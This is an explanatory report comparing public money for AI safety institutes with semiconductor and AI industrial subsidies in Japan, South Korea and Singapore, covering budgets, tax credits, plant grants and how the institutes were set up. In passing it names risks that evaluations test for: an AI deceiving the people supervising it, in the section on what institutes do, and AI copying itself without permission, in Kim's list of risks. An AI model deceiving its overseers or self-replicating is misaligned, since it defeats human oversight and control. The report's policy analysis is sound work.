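# AI safety institutes and industrial subsidies in Japan, South Korea and Singapore: public money compared

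## The institutes, the subsidies and the kinds of public money being compared

Japan, South Korea and Singapore each set up a state-backed AI safety institute in 2024 to test AI systems for risks and write methods or guidance for doing so. All three governments also spend far more on semiconductors, computing power and AI models built at home. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Cabinet Office's April 2026 draft plan for strengthening Japan's institute, put its staff at 31. For the fiscal year that began that month, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) planned to spend ¥1,239 billion on AI and chips, according to its budget summary, *経済産業省関係 令和８年度当初予算案の概要* (2025). A staff count and a budget cannot be compared directly, and even two sums in yen may put quite different burdens on taxpayers.

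### What an AI safety institute does

The model for these institutes is British. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out three jobs for the new body: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies and academics. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether a system can help a novice develop a chemical weapon, or whether it can deceive the people supervising it. Ministers gave the institute no power over releases and wrote that it would not certify any system as safe.

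Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were much alike. All three were technical government bodies that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and had no power to regulate. They classed Singapore's institute as only potentially similar because they lacked information about it, and South Korea's was not yet on their list. They also reported critics' complaint that the institutes' close work with industry put their impartiality in doubt.

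The institutes do different mixes of work, so their costs differ. Japan's Cabinet Office contrasts the UK and the US, which build testing capacity inside government, with Singapore, Canada and South Korea, which in its view rely on open-source tools and the research community. In a July 2026 slide deck, Japan's institute describes its role as supporting the government, acting as a hub for domestic research and helping to build international consensus (J-AISI, 2026). A small team can write a good guide to testing, but testing the newest models before release takes specialist engineers, access granted by the developers and substantial computing power. A low budget may therefore reflect a narrower job as much as a lack of interest.

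The idea spread through a series of summits. The UK and the US both announced institutes in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. At the next summit, in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which declared a shared ambition to form a network. The network first met that November in San Francisco. NIST, the American standards agency, lists the ten initial members in its fact sheet on the meeting, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International …* (2024): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become members. Kenya had not signed, but joined after two US cabinet secretaries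 named it as the final member in September, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint test, on Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the model's general academic knowledge, whether it made false statements about a text it was given, and its performance across languages. The main lesson of this pilot was that small differences in how two teams set up a test can change the result. This gives the institutes a practical reason to agree on procedures, whatever each of them spends.

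In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The British and American bodies had renamed themselves earlier that year, as the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network still had ten members in July 2026, when it met in Seoul and completed its first joint guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance, which is for outside evaluators.

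### Why governments pay for chips and computing power

Chip production runs through a long chain of specialised steps, some of which only a few firms or places can carry out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, examined each segment of that chain for bottlenecks and vulnerabilities in *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* (2025). A government that fears an export ban or an earthquake could disrupt one of these steps has a reason to subsidise a factory at home, and it also sees its rivals doing so. In *Industrial subsidies hit USD 108 billion and reshape global competition* (2026), the OECD estimates that Chinese firms received three to eight times the subsidies of competitors in OECD economies between 2005 and 2024. It attributes to subsidies about 22% of the market share that expanding firms gained over two decades, and 60% for Chinese firms. Japan's industry minister argued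 in a New Year message, *令和８年経済産業大臣年頭所感* (Akazawa, 2025), that the United States, China and Europe are running large industrial policies in their own interest, and that Japan, with a shrinking workforce, needs public and private investment to raise what it can produce. Subsidies that are small beside a company's sales may still decide a particular investment, as the OECD noted in *How governments back the largest manufacturing firms* (2025). None of this shows that taxpayers get their money's worth, since a country can gain market share and still overpay for it.

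Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks. Few universities or young companies can afford that much computing power, or compute, so governments buy or rent the machines and allot time on them, or pay developers' bills. The UK took the first approach with Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for researchers that it announced shortly before its safety institute. Japan's stated motive is broader. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers in December 2025 that AI bears directly on industrial competitiveness and national security, and ordered the development of a domestic foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt) for robots, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. METI's budget has a single line of ¥387.3 billion for that model, with no split between computing time, data and wages. Governments also buy compute for safety work. Part of the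 new money for Japan's institute is for machines on which to run its own tests, so this comparison classifies compute spending as safety or industrial subsidy mainly by its purpose.

### Grants, shares, guarantees and tax relief

A grant is money the recipient keeps if it does what it promised. Commissioned research is closer to a purchase, because the ministry orders work and receives the result. For example, METI has set aside ¥980 million in fiscal 2026 for commissioned surveys connected with its next-generation chip programme.

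In an equity investment, the state buys shares, which it may later sell at a profit or a loss, and it may lose everything. METI's budget includes ¥150 billion of equity investment to mass-produce next-generation chips, up from ¥100 billion a year earlier. Jiji Press, in *Japan Eyes 1.5-Fold Rise in Industry Min. FY 2026 Budget* (2025), reported the same sum as "aid" to companies including Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker. The word is fair enough, but the story doesn't mention that the state gets shares in return.

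With a loan guarantee, the state promises to repay a bank if the borrower cannot. The budget needs to cover only expected losses and running costs, so a small appropriation can support a large amount of lending. METI's figures also include a related but much larger promise, separate from the AI and chip money. The government is giving Nippon Export and Investment Insurance, a state-backed insurer, ¥1.78 trillion in special bonds to support Japanese investment in the United States. The bonds may never cost the government anything, because the insurer can turn them into cash only if it faces huge claims and private banks cannot lend in time. They are worth more than half of METI's ¥3,069.3 billion budget but are not part of it.

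A tax credit lets a company subtract part of its investment from its tax bill. The government collects less tax instead of paying money out, so the support doesn't appear in lists of spending. The OECD reports that Japan, South Korea and the United States rely more on tax concessions, while Europe relies more on grants and China on cheap loans from state-linked banks. Counting appropriations alone will therefore understate what Japan and South Korea do for industry. Cheap loans are also a subsidy, equal to the interest the borrower saves. *Measuring distortions in international markets*, an earlier OECD study of 21 large chip firms, counted more than $50 billion of government support in 2014–18 and found that below-market debt and equity were particularly large in this industry.

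An operating grant is a yearly lump sum that a public agency spends on wages, rent and core work. METI gives one to IPA, the agency that houses the secretariat of Japan AISI. The budget summary lists this grant under digital policy as an unspecified part of ¥7.8 billion, a common notation in Japanese budgets, so any institute costs that IPA pays from it are not shown separately. IPA also channels industrial money. METI's *令和８年度歳出概算要求書*, the ministry's request for its special chip and AI account, lists capital for IPA under its own heading, next to operating grants for two state research agencies.

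An invented case shows how far apart these forms can be. Suppose a government announces "¥100 billion for a chip plant". Leaving out interest and any later tax revenue, the cost could be any of the following:

| What the ¥100 billion is | Treasury pays at the start | Treasury's eventual cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| A grant | ¥100bn | ¥100bn |
| Shares, which the state later sells for ¥70bn | ¥100bn | ¥30bn |
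| A guaranteed bank loan, with a one-in-ten chance of default and half the money recovered | nothing | ¥5bn on average, ¥50bn after a default |
| The company's own investment, with a 20% tax credit | nothing | ¥20bn in lost revenue |

The shares could also become worthless, in which case they cost as much as the grant. An accurate comparison has to separate these forms of public money where governments publish enough detail, and otherwise call the sum an announced total.

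Headline figures also look larger when they cover several years. At the network's launch, South Korea committed $7.2 million over four years, or $1.8 million a year, to research on AI-generated content through its institute's programme. A table of budgets compiled by Araujo and colleagues in 2024 lists £100 million for the British institute until 2030, but $10 million for the American one for 2024/25 alone. It lists the budget of Japan's institute as "unclear".

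Totals also depend on what they include. The Japanese Cabinet Office's government-wide tally, *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, lists ¥502.7 billion for AI in fiscal 2026, less than half of METI's figure for AI and chips. Both figures include the ¥387.3 billion for the robot model, so adding them would count that money twice.

### Fiscal years, supplementary budgets and exchange rates

The fiscal year runs from April to March in Japan and Singapore and follows the calendar year in South Korea. "Fiscal 2026" therefore ends in December 2026 in South Korea and in March 2027 in the other two countries. The two periods overlap for nine months, from April to December 2026.

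Japan's supplementary budgets complicate the comparison more than the three-month gap does. Parliament passes them during a fiscal year, often near its end, and much of the money pays for work in the next one. Yamazaki (2026), of the think tank Climate Integrate, notes that official budget papers group a supplementary budget with the following year's initial budget. Parliament passed the ¥18 trillion supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 on 16 December 2025 and the ¥122 trillion initial budget for fiscal 2026 on 7 April 2026, and the papers combine them as ¥140 trillion. Because the second vote came a week into the new fiscal year, the government also needed a stopgap budget. It covered the chip and AI account too (METI, *令和8年度内閣府、文部科学省、経済産業省及び環境省所管エネルギー対策特別会計歳入歳出暫定予算予定額各目明細書*). The stopgap is an advance on the year's money and does not add to it.

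The figures for both AI safety institutes and industrial subsidies depend on which budgets are counted. Japan's Ministry of Finance, in *令和８年度予算のポイント* (2025), puts support for AI and chips at ¥1.2 trillion in the initial budget and about ¥1.5 trillion when the preceding supplementary budget is included. The ¥8.8 billion for strengthening Japan AISI comes wholly from the supplementary budget, so a comparison of initial budgets alone would omit it. The increase in METI's AI and chip line from ¥332.8 billion to ¥1,239 billion is also between initial budgets and excludes any supplementary funding in either year.

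Takaichi wants to end the reliance on supplementary budgets, a change that will make fiscal 2027 hard to compare with earlier years. METI planned to request ¥7,726.8 billion, about two and a half times its previous request, partly because it moved items it would usually seek later into the initial budget, as Jiji Press reported in *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* (2026). The request includes ¥1,434.2 billion for robot AI, chip production and other purposes. That is more than the previous year's ¥1,239 billion but roughly level with the ¥1.5 trillion that includes the supplementary budget, though the categories do not match exactly.

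Dollar conversions here use ¥150, ₩1,400 and S$1.30 to the US dollar. The yen rate follows Japan's Cabinet Office, which converts $10 million into about ¥1.5 billion; its figures also imply ¥200 to the pound. The won and Singapore dollar rates are round assumptions close to 2025 market levels. The choice of rate makes little difference. For example, METI converts $550 billion into about ¥80 trillion, which implies ¥145 to the dollar and would raise its AI and chip budget from $8.3 billion to $8.5 billion. The ratio of safety to industrial spending within one country does not depend on exchange rates, provided both sums are in the same currency.

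### Counting staff

Headcounts are also hard to compare. The 31 people at Japan AISI include some who also hold posts at IPA or at RIKEN, a state research institute. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo, according to J-AISI. The Cabinet Office doesn't say how staff divide their time, but if, hypothetically, ten of the 31 worked at the institute one day a week and the rest worked there full time, it would have the labour of 23 full-time employees. The same Cabinet Office page lists about 30 people at the American centre, based on 2024 information and also without a breakdown, so the similarity between the two headcounts may mean little.

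Secondment, the loan of an employee by one organisation to another, also makes the cost harder to measure. In its April plan, the Cabinet Office was arranging for ministries to lend the institute 13 officials for one or two years each, after which they would take their experience back to their ministries. If a ministry keeps paying its official's salary, the institute's staff grows but its budget does not, so the calculated spending per head is too low. The figure can also be too high, because Japan AISI has contracted out work to companies such as the electronics group NEC, whose engineers are not counted as its staff.

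## Chip subsidies and trust research before the safety institutes, 2021 to 2023

By the end of 2023, before any of the three countries had an AI safety institute, Japan's parliament had put ¥1,699 billion into a fund for chip factories, and South Korea had nearly doubled its tax credit for large companies that invest in chipmaking. Singapore had begun funding a research centre for trustworthy digital technology with a S$50 million grant, and its safety institute later took over both.

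### How Japan certifies a chip plant

Japan had to change its law before it could pay for factories on this scale. NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research for METI, could not fund construction, and it needed parliament's permission to run a multi-year fund for anything other than research. Parliament gave it both powers on 20 December 2021, and the changes took effect on 1 March 2022. In its outline of the law, METI argued that an advanced plant costs hundreds of billions or trillions of yen, and that other governments were already offering several hundred billion per project.

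The scheme is part of a law on 5G mobile networks, so it covers chips that such networks need and few places in the world can make. A company submits a plan to the industry minister for certification. The plan must be realistic and fit the ministry's guidelines. The company must keep up production for a minimum period, protect its technical secrets and help keep supply in Japan stable, for example by raising output in a shortage. Once the minister certifies the plan, NEDO pays up to half the cost over several years, after the company reports what it has done. NEDO can also subsidise the interest on the company's bank loans. If the company breaks the terms, the minister can cancel the certificate and demand the money back.

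METI's slide deck *半導体政策の動向* (June 2025) puts the money set aside for the scheme at about ¥2.2 trillion. It came from four supplementary budgets: ¥617.0 billion for fiscal 2021, ¥450.0 billion for 2022, ¥632.2 billion for 2023 and ¥471.4 billion for 2024. Parliament passed the last of these after the safety institutes had opened, so the figure for the end of 2023 is lower.

Little of this money had left the fund by then. A NEDO programme sheet shows payments of ¥349.2 billion up to March 2024, about a fifth of what parliament had approved. Payments reached ¥831.1 billion by March 2026, and NEDO has budgeted another ¥578.7 billion for fiscal 2026. Parliament approved that money years ago, so it does not appear in the national budget for fiscal 2026.

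METI's deck lists six certified plans:

| Certified | Company and place | Product | Maximum aid | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| June 2022 | TSMC, Kumamoto (first plant) | Logic chips | ¥476.0bn | $8.6bn |
| July 2022 | Kioxia, Yokkaichi | Flash memory | ¥92.9bn | ¥278.8bn |
| September 2022 | Micron, Hiroshima | DRAM memory | ¥46.5bn | ¥139.4bn |
| October 2023 | Micron, Hiroshima | DRAM memory | ¥167.0bn | about ¥500bn |
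| February 2024 | Kioxia, Yokkaichi and Kitakami | Flash memory | ¥150.0bn | about ¥450bn |
| February 2024 | TSMC, Kumamoto (second plant) | Logic chips | ¥732.0bn | $13.9bn |

The ceilings add up to ¥1,664 billion, nearly three quarters of it for TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. TSMC also got better terms than the four memory projects, which can each receive a third of their planned investment. Its first Kumamoto grant is worth about 37% of the planned investment at ¥150 to the dollar, and was worth more at the stronger yen of 2022. The minister approved the last two of the six plans in February 2024, the same month Japan set up its safety institute. NEDO added a seventh, for Micron, in 2025.

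A separate economic security law covers older types of chip and the machines and materials for making them. By December 2024 METI had certified 23 projects under that law, with up to about ¥418.5 billion in aid. The largest award, ¥129.4 billion, went to Rohm and Toshiba for chips that control electric power, and a Sony unit got ¥230 million to recycle neon gas. The state also has a fund for roads, sewers and industrial water near the big plants. Its first round came to ¥6 billion, and almost half of it went to Kumamoto.

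### TSMC's two plants in Kumamoto

Koichi Hagiuda, then industry minister, announced the first certificate on 17 June 2022. The applicants were TSMC and JASM, its joint venture with Sony and the car-parts maker Denso. According to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Hagiuda (Excerpt)* (2022), Hagiuda called it "a very large grant" and expected many challenges, especially in finding enough skilled workers. The plant was due to ship its first chips in December 2024.

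This was not a direct subsidy for AI. Fortune (2024) described the plant's products as logic chips for camera sensors and cars. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and this plant was to make chips at 12 to 28 nanometres. The processors that train large AI models use much newer generations. Budget lines that combine "AI and chips" can therefore include much spending that has little to do with AI.

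For the second plant, TSMC planned chips of 6 and 12 nanometres, plus a 40-nanometre line that the government would not support. DIGITIMES reported that, to receive the aid, the plant had to stay in production for more than ten years and buy half its silicon wafers, the discs on which chips are made, from Japanese manufacturers. It put the direct subsidy for the two plants at 40% of their cost. TechNode's *TSMC begins construction of Kumamoto second fab with $13.9 billion investment* (2025) reported that construction began in October 2025 and predicted that the two sites would employ more than 3,400 people. The possible aid of ¥1,208 billion works out at roughly ¥355 million a job, though METI's main aim was a secure supply of chips.

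TSMC announced in February 2026 that it would instead make 3-nanometre chips, the first of that generation to be made in Japan, because it expected more demand from AI. METI approved the new plan on 16 October. Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026) gives the new capacity as 6,000 wafers a month, an eighth of the 48,000 planned before, with production starting in December 2028, about a year later than planned. METI attributes the lower volume to the more advanced product and describes the 6,000 wafers as a first phase. TSMC intends to expand if it gets more public money.

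So the second plant's final cost to taxpayers is not yet known. METI has included the necessary aid in its budget request for fiscal 2027, and the ¥732 billion ceiling applies to the old plan. The first plant is also shrinking, and will drop the 12- and 16-nanometre chips and make 45,000 wafers a month instead of the planned 55,000.

METI justifies the spending partly with an estimate by Kyushu Financial Group, a regional banking company, that chip investment will generate ¥11.2 trillion of economic activity in Kumamoto over ten years. The estimate covers the prefecture's whole electronics industry, including Sony and Mitsubishi Electric, so not all of that activity would result from the subsidies. Some of it might otherwise have taken place elsewhere in Japan. A more visible local gain is that Kikuyo, the town that hosts the plants, has used its extra tax revenue to make school lunches free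 since April 2025.

### Rapidus, a new company built on public research money

The Kumamoto scheme pays an established manufacturer to bring technology it already has. Rapidus was much riskier. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony, NTT and SoftBank, founded it in August 2022 to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips by 2027, although no Japanese company had made logic chips anywhere near that advanced. Together, the founders put in only ¥7.3 billion.

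The government provided nearly all the other funding. METI announced ¥70 billion in November 2022 and up to ¥260 billion more in April 2023, for a total of up to ¥330 billion, or about 45 times the founders' capital. Legally, this money paid for commissioned research, though news reports usually call it a subsidy. NEDO pays for such research from a different fund from the one for certified plants, so these sums are in addition to the ¥2.2 trillion. The difference from a grant matters less than usual here, because the company would have had almost no money without the state's orders.

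Much of the early work took place in the United States. Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, to learn how to make a new type of transistor, and the two companies presented results at a conference in December 2024. The trial production line in Chitose, Hokkaido, began starting up in April 2025. Two months later, METI still listed financing, moving from development to mass production, and finding customers as the tasks ahead. Public support has since grown many times over, including one later addition of ¥631.5 billion, according to The Nation's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production*.

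### South Korea's tax credits

South Korea already had two of the world's largest memory-chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, so it did not need to attract or create a manufacturer. Its main tool in these years was a tax credit on new investment.

In December 2022 the National Assembly raised the credit for large companies from 6% to 8%, which the industry thought far too low. The government made a new proposal in January, and on 30 March 2023 the Assembly approved 15% for large and medium-sized companies and 25% for small ones. The higher rates applied to a list of "national strategic technologies" that included batteries and vaccines as well as chips. In February 2025 the Assembly added five percentage points for chips only.

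| Credit on chip investment | Until 2022 | December 2022 law | March 2023 law | February 2025 law |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large companies | 6% | 8% | 15% | 20% |
| Medium-sized companies | 8% | 8% | 15% | 20% |
| Small companies | 16% | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| Value to a large company investing ₩10 trillion | ₩0.6tn | ₩0.8tn | ₩1.5tn | ₩2.0tn |

If a large company spent ₩10 trillion on a plant and all of it qualified for the tax credit, the March 2023 law would let the company subtract ₩1.5 trillion, or about $1.1 billion, from its tax bills. That is ₩700 billion more than the ₩800 billion allowed under the December 2022 law. In practice, the credit is mainly for equipment, and land and buildings do not count.

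For 2023 only, companies also received a 10% bonus on investment above their average for the previous three years. If the company in the example had averaged ₩6 trillion a year, the bonus would apply to the remaining ₩4 trillion and add ₩0.4 trillion, for a total of ₩1.9 trillion.

A tax credit, unlike a grant such as TSMC's, is only useful to a company that owes tax. The chip market slumped in 2023 and SK Hynix made a large loss, so the new rates were initially worth little to it. Companies can carry unused credits forward to later years, so the treasury may lose the revenue long after the plant is built.

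The Korean credit also has no equivalent of the minister's certificate with its ceiling for each plant. Any company that makes a qualifying investment can claim the credit, so the total depends on how much the industry builds. Because tax credits don't count as spending, this support does not appear in South Korea's appropriations for 2023. Most of the packages that do appear in the country's appropriations came from 2024 onwards.

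Japan has since added a tax credit of its own, and METI began taking applications for it in March 2025. The credit rewards production instead of investment. A maker of microcontrollers, the small chips that run cars and appliances, can deduct between ¥7,000 and ¥16,000 per wafer, depending on the technology. The credit can reduce a company's corporate tax by at most 20% in any year.

### Singapore's S$50 million for digital trust

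Singapore's safety institute has an older source of money than Japan's or South Korea's. In July 2021 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the digital sector, and the National Research Foundation promised S$50 million over five years for "digital trust". IMDA's *Singapore to invest S$50 million over next five years* (2021) lists three areas of work: analysing data without exposing it, verifying identity online, and testing whether digital technology is safe and trustworthy. IMDA's stated aim was to win Singapore a share of the world market for such technology, which it expected to grow fast.

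The money went to the Digital Trust Centre, which the government launched at Nanyang Technological University in June 2022. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) lists four tasks for the centre. It funds research at universities and institutes, and it helps academics and companies turn the results into products. It also runs a sandbox, a protected setting where businesses can try the technology on data-sharing problems, and is to train 100 research specialists, some of them doctoral students on the centre's scholarships. One early project, with a Canadian partner, was to show how organisations in different countries could use each other's data without breaching privacy rules.

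The grant began on 1 October 2022, according to the Digital Trust Centre. That was two months before the release of ChatGPT and 13 months before the UK announced the first AI safety institute. Singapore later designated the centre as its AI safety institute, and the centre still lists the S$50 million as its source of funding.

The S$50 million is not all for AI safety, because it also pays for work on privacy and digital identity that would have gone ahead without any safety institute. At the exchange rate used here, it is about $38 million, or $7.7 million a year over five years. IMDA's announcements do not break the sum down by the four tasks or give the share for AI. The first Kumamoto factory grant alone could be more than 80 times as large as the full amount. Singapore made its big commitments to AI after the government published a new national AI strategy in December 2023.

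### AI Verify

While the university was setting up its centre, IMDA and Singapore's privacy regulator themselves built a testing tool called AI Verify and released a trial version in May 2022. It combines software that runs technical tests on an AI system with a checklist about how the company manages the system, and produces a report for managers and business partners. By the launch, ten organisations had tried it or commented on it, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Singapore Airlines.

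Companies use AI Verify voluntarily on their own systems to check a developer's claims against test results. According to the official release, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), the tool sets no ethical standards, and a system that has gone through it may still be biased or unsafe.

The checklist relies heavily on paperwork. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* now has 106 checks under 11 principles, including transparency, fairness and human oversight. One check is whether a company has a policy on what it tells consumers about its AI, and the required evidence is a document containing that policy. Such a check can show that a company has never thought about the question, but not whether staff follow the policy. It is also very different from the tests for dangerous abilities that the British institute was set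 up to run.

In June 2023 IMDA published the software's code for anyone to use and launched the AI Verify Foundation to develop it further. *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), the official announcement carried by PR Newswire, lists seven "premier members" who were to guide the foundation's strategy: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek. The companies brought expertise that a small regulator would struggle to hire. They also gained a say in the design of tests that they might later use to vouch for their own products. The original framework was for older kinds of AI, such as systems that score or classify, and the foundation did not extend it to generative AI until May 2025.

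## The founding of the three institutes in 2024

All three governments placed their AI safety institute inside a body that already existed.

| | Japan | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 14 February 2024 | 22 May 2024 | 27 November 2024 |
| Host | IPA, an agency of METI | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | ETRI, a state electronics research institute |
| Time since the public announcement | 55 days | none | about six months |
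| Early staff | 25 or 26 in July 2024 | no figure in the university's notice | 8 at the opening |

### Japan: an office inside IPA

On 14 December 2023 the digital policy group of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed a safety institute that would cut across ministries and bring in specialists in national security, cybersecurity and AI. In its paper, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), the group said the institute should write standards, do research and train people in AI governance. The group also noted that the officials on the government's existing AI teams did that work on top of other jobs, and it asked for some dedicated staff.

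Prime Minister Fumio Kishida took up the idea a week later at a meeting of the government's AI Strategy Council. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), he said that Britain and the United States had created such bodies and that Japan needed one too, to study how to evaluate AI safety and to draw up standards. It was to open around January.

Kishida named no budget for the institute when he announced it. Sanae Takaichi, then the science minister, told the same meeting that parliament had passed the year's supplementary budget on 29 November, with about ¥300 billion for AI. Because that was three weeks before the announcement, any money for the institute had to come out of sums already approved or wait for the next budget.

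Japan's institute opened on 14 February. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists three provisional tasks: studying standards for evaluating AI safety, working on how to carry out the evaluations, and cooperating with similar institutes abroad. IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center formed five teams to serve as the secretariat, covering planning, technology, guidelines, international standards and security.

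The Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024) sets out an early timetable for Japan's institute that consists mostly of documents. The teams were to translate an American framework for managing AI risks by the end of March and compare it with Japan's own guidelines for business by the end of May. They were also to produce a list of things to check in an evaluation by July and, by August, draft a procedure for red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The timetable did not require the institute to test any company's model itself. Japan AISI's slide deck from that June, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), states that the institute "is not an R&D organization".

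The first director, Akiko Murakami, had been an AI researcher at IBM Japan and was chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan. Murakami kept the insurance job, according to the minutes of the first meeting with the ministries (Japan's Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024)). Kenji Hiramoto became the institute's secretary general in February and a deputy director in April, while continuing to head IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center.

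Ten ministries and agencies had a say in the institute, including the science ministry, the police and the defence ministry. Their joint council was to meet two or three times a year, and a steering committee under Murakami was to meet monthly. Four national research institutes also took part: RIKEN and the institutes for communications technology, informatics and industrial science. METI's launch notice does not list RIKEN, but the Cabinet Office's paper does, and RIKEN's president attended the first meeting on 29 February.

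These organisations could send committee members, lend employees or give their own staff a second post at the institute. At the February meeting, Takaichi asked them for people as well as ideas. In August the four research institutes and IPA signed a partnership agreement for joint research and surveys, according to Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). The agreement gave the institute access to scientists it did not employ.

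In a July talk, *AI 規制について* (平本, 2024), Hiramoto said that the Japanese institute had 25 or 26 people and had been working in earnest only since April. Hiramoto put most foreign institutes at 30 to 40 people and the EU's AI Office at about 60, and said that all of them were still setting up. By January 2025 the Japanese institute had about 30 people, counting part-timers.

### Singapore: a new title for a university centre

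On 22 May 2024, in the week of the Seoul summit, IMDA designated the existing Digital Trust Centre at NTU as Singapore's AI safety institute, so the country didn't have to hire a team or find an office. The university's one-sentence notice, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024), doesn't name a director or give the number of staff, so the institute's starting size can't be compared with those of the other two.

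The notice mentions no new money either. In *About Us*, Singapore AISI lists only the centre's existing S$50 million grant as its funding. That grant had been running for nearly 20 months by the day of the designation. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, compared the institutes in September 2024 but could not find out how much of the grant remained (*The global AI safety institute network, explained*).

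Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists four initial areas of interest:

- testing and evaluation
- safe model design, development and deployment
- content assurance, which means making it clear where and how AI has generated content
- governance and policy

This was a wider research programme than Japan's, because it included making models safer as well as checking them. The centre's topics include filters for harmful output, ways to remove something a model has learned, and using one language model to attack another. It also aims to trace harmful AI-generated media to whoever made them. One topic, giving language models specialist knowledge of a particular field, looks more like product development than safety.

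The centre matches six research projects to the institute's work. Three are at its own university, two at the state research agency A*STAR and one at the National University of Singapore. A project on preventing hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, is clearly relevant. Another, on checking computations when some participants are malicious, is less closely related, though the centre files it under improving language models.

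IMDA is the institute's "overall government agency". It writes basic policy and deals with other countries' institutes, while the centre leads the research and the two share the technical work. In practice, "Singapore AISI" has meant both a university centre and part of a government agency from the start, so counting only the centre's staff would miss some of the people involved.

### South Korea: from the Seoul summit to Pangyo

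South Korea announced its institute at the summit it hosted in May 2024, as CSIS noted, and then spent six months planning it. Officials from the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) visited Britain, the United States and Japan to see how their institutes worked, and consulted advisory and preparatory committees at home. On 18 October the ministry presented the plan to a 25-member strategy committee that includes the prime minister.

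The same meeting approved a three-year plan for cloud computing. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported that the government would set up a ₩45 billion fund (about $32 million) for AI and online software, and would consider a tax credit for investment in cloud services. The article gives no budget for the safety institute.

The institute became part of ETRI, with offices in Pangyo, just south of Seoul. Its goals were to improve the scientific understanding of AI safety, develop policy, and help Korean AI companies make their products safe. The plan set up three research divisions, described in Korea AISI's *Organization*. The policy division works with foreign institutes and handles AI risks to national security. The evaluation division classifies risks, tests systems and builds the facilities for this work. The technology division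 plans and carries out basic research.

Korea AISI's first director was Kim Myuhng-joo, an information security professor at Seoul Women's University. Kim had worked on security and digital ethics for more than 30 years, according to the institute's *AISI Leadership*. At the opening on 27 November, Kim told reporters, "We will be a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency." The Asia Business Daily also reported Kim's promise that Korean AI companies would face no obstacles when they expanded abroad.

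Kim had already begun work on that promise. At the network's meeting in San Francisco the week before, Kim had asked European officials how Korean companies that followed Korean AI law might be exempted from European rules, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). South Korea did not yet have such a law, but Kim hoped that the National Assembly would pass the AI Basic Act and that it would be compatible with the EU's law.

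On the opening day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies, including the big South Korean technology companies Naver, KT and Kakao, joined a consortium led by the institute. The members agreed to work together on policy, evaluation and research, and to develop and try out a framework for AI safety, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. The consortium was a cheap way for a small institute to get expertise, but it also meant that companies would help shape tests of products like their own.

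The October plan had called for ten ETRI employees at the start, plus staff on loan from other institutions. The institute opened with eight people, all from ETRI. It was to grow to 18 by January 2025 and eventually to about 30.

In its report on the opening, The Asia Business Daily said this was too few people to support both international cooperation and thorough safety work, and blamed the decision to make the institute an affiliate of ETRI. It compared the institute with its British counterpart, which had about 130 staff and reportedly paid as much as ₩200 million (about $143,000) a year. The comparison is a little unfair because the British institute had started a year earlier, but the criticism also holds for the long-term plan, since 30 people would be less than a quarter of the British total.

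### No power to demand a model

The three mandates covered different risks. Japan AISI defines AI safety broadly, as a state in which AI is safe and fair, protects privacy, resists attack and is open to checking. At the Korean opening, Kim listed deepfakes and software faults among the risks, but also AI that copies itself without permission, AI weapons and superintelligence. Singapore's areas of interest were closer to the everyday problems of companies that build or use language models.

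None of the three institutes could compel a developer to submit a model for testing. Hiramoto described Japan's institute as technical support for the parts of government considering regulation. Kim had ruled out a regulatory role for South Korea's institute, and Singapore's was a university research centre. This was normal at the time, as the British and American institutes had no such power either. The exception was the EU's AI Office, which acts as the EU's safety institute and can use legal powers under the AI Act (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

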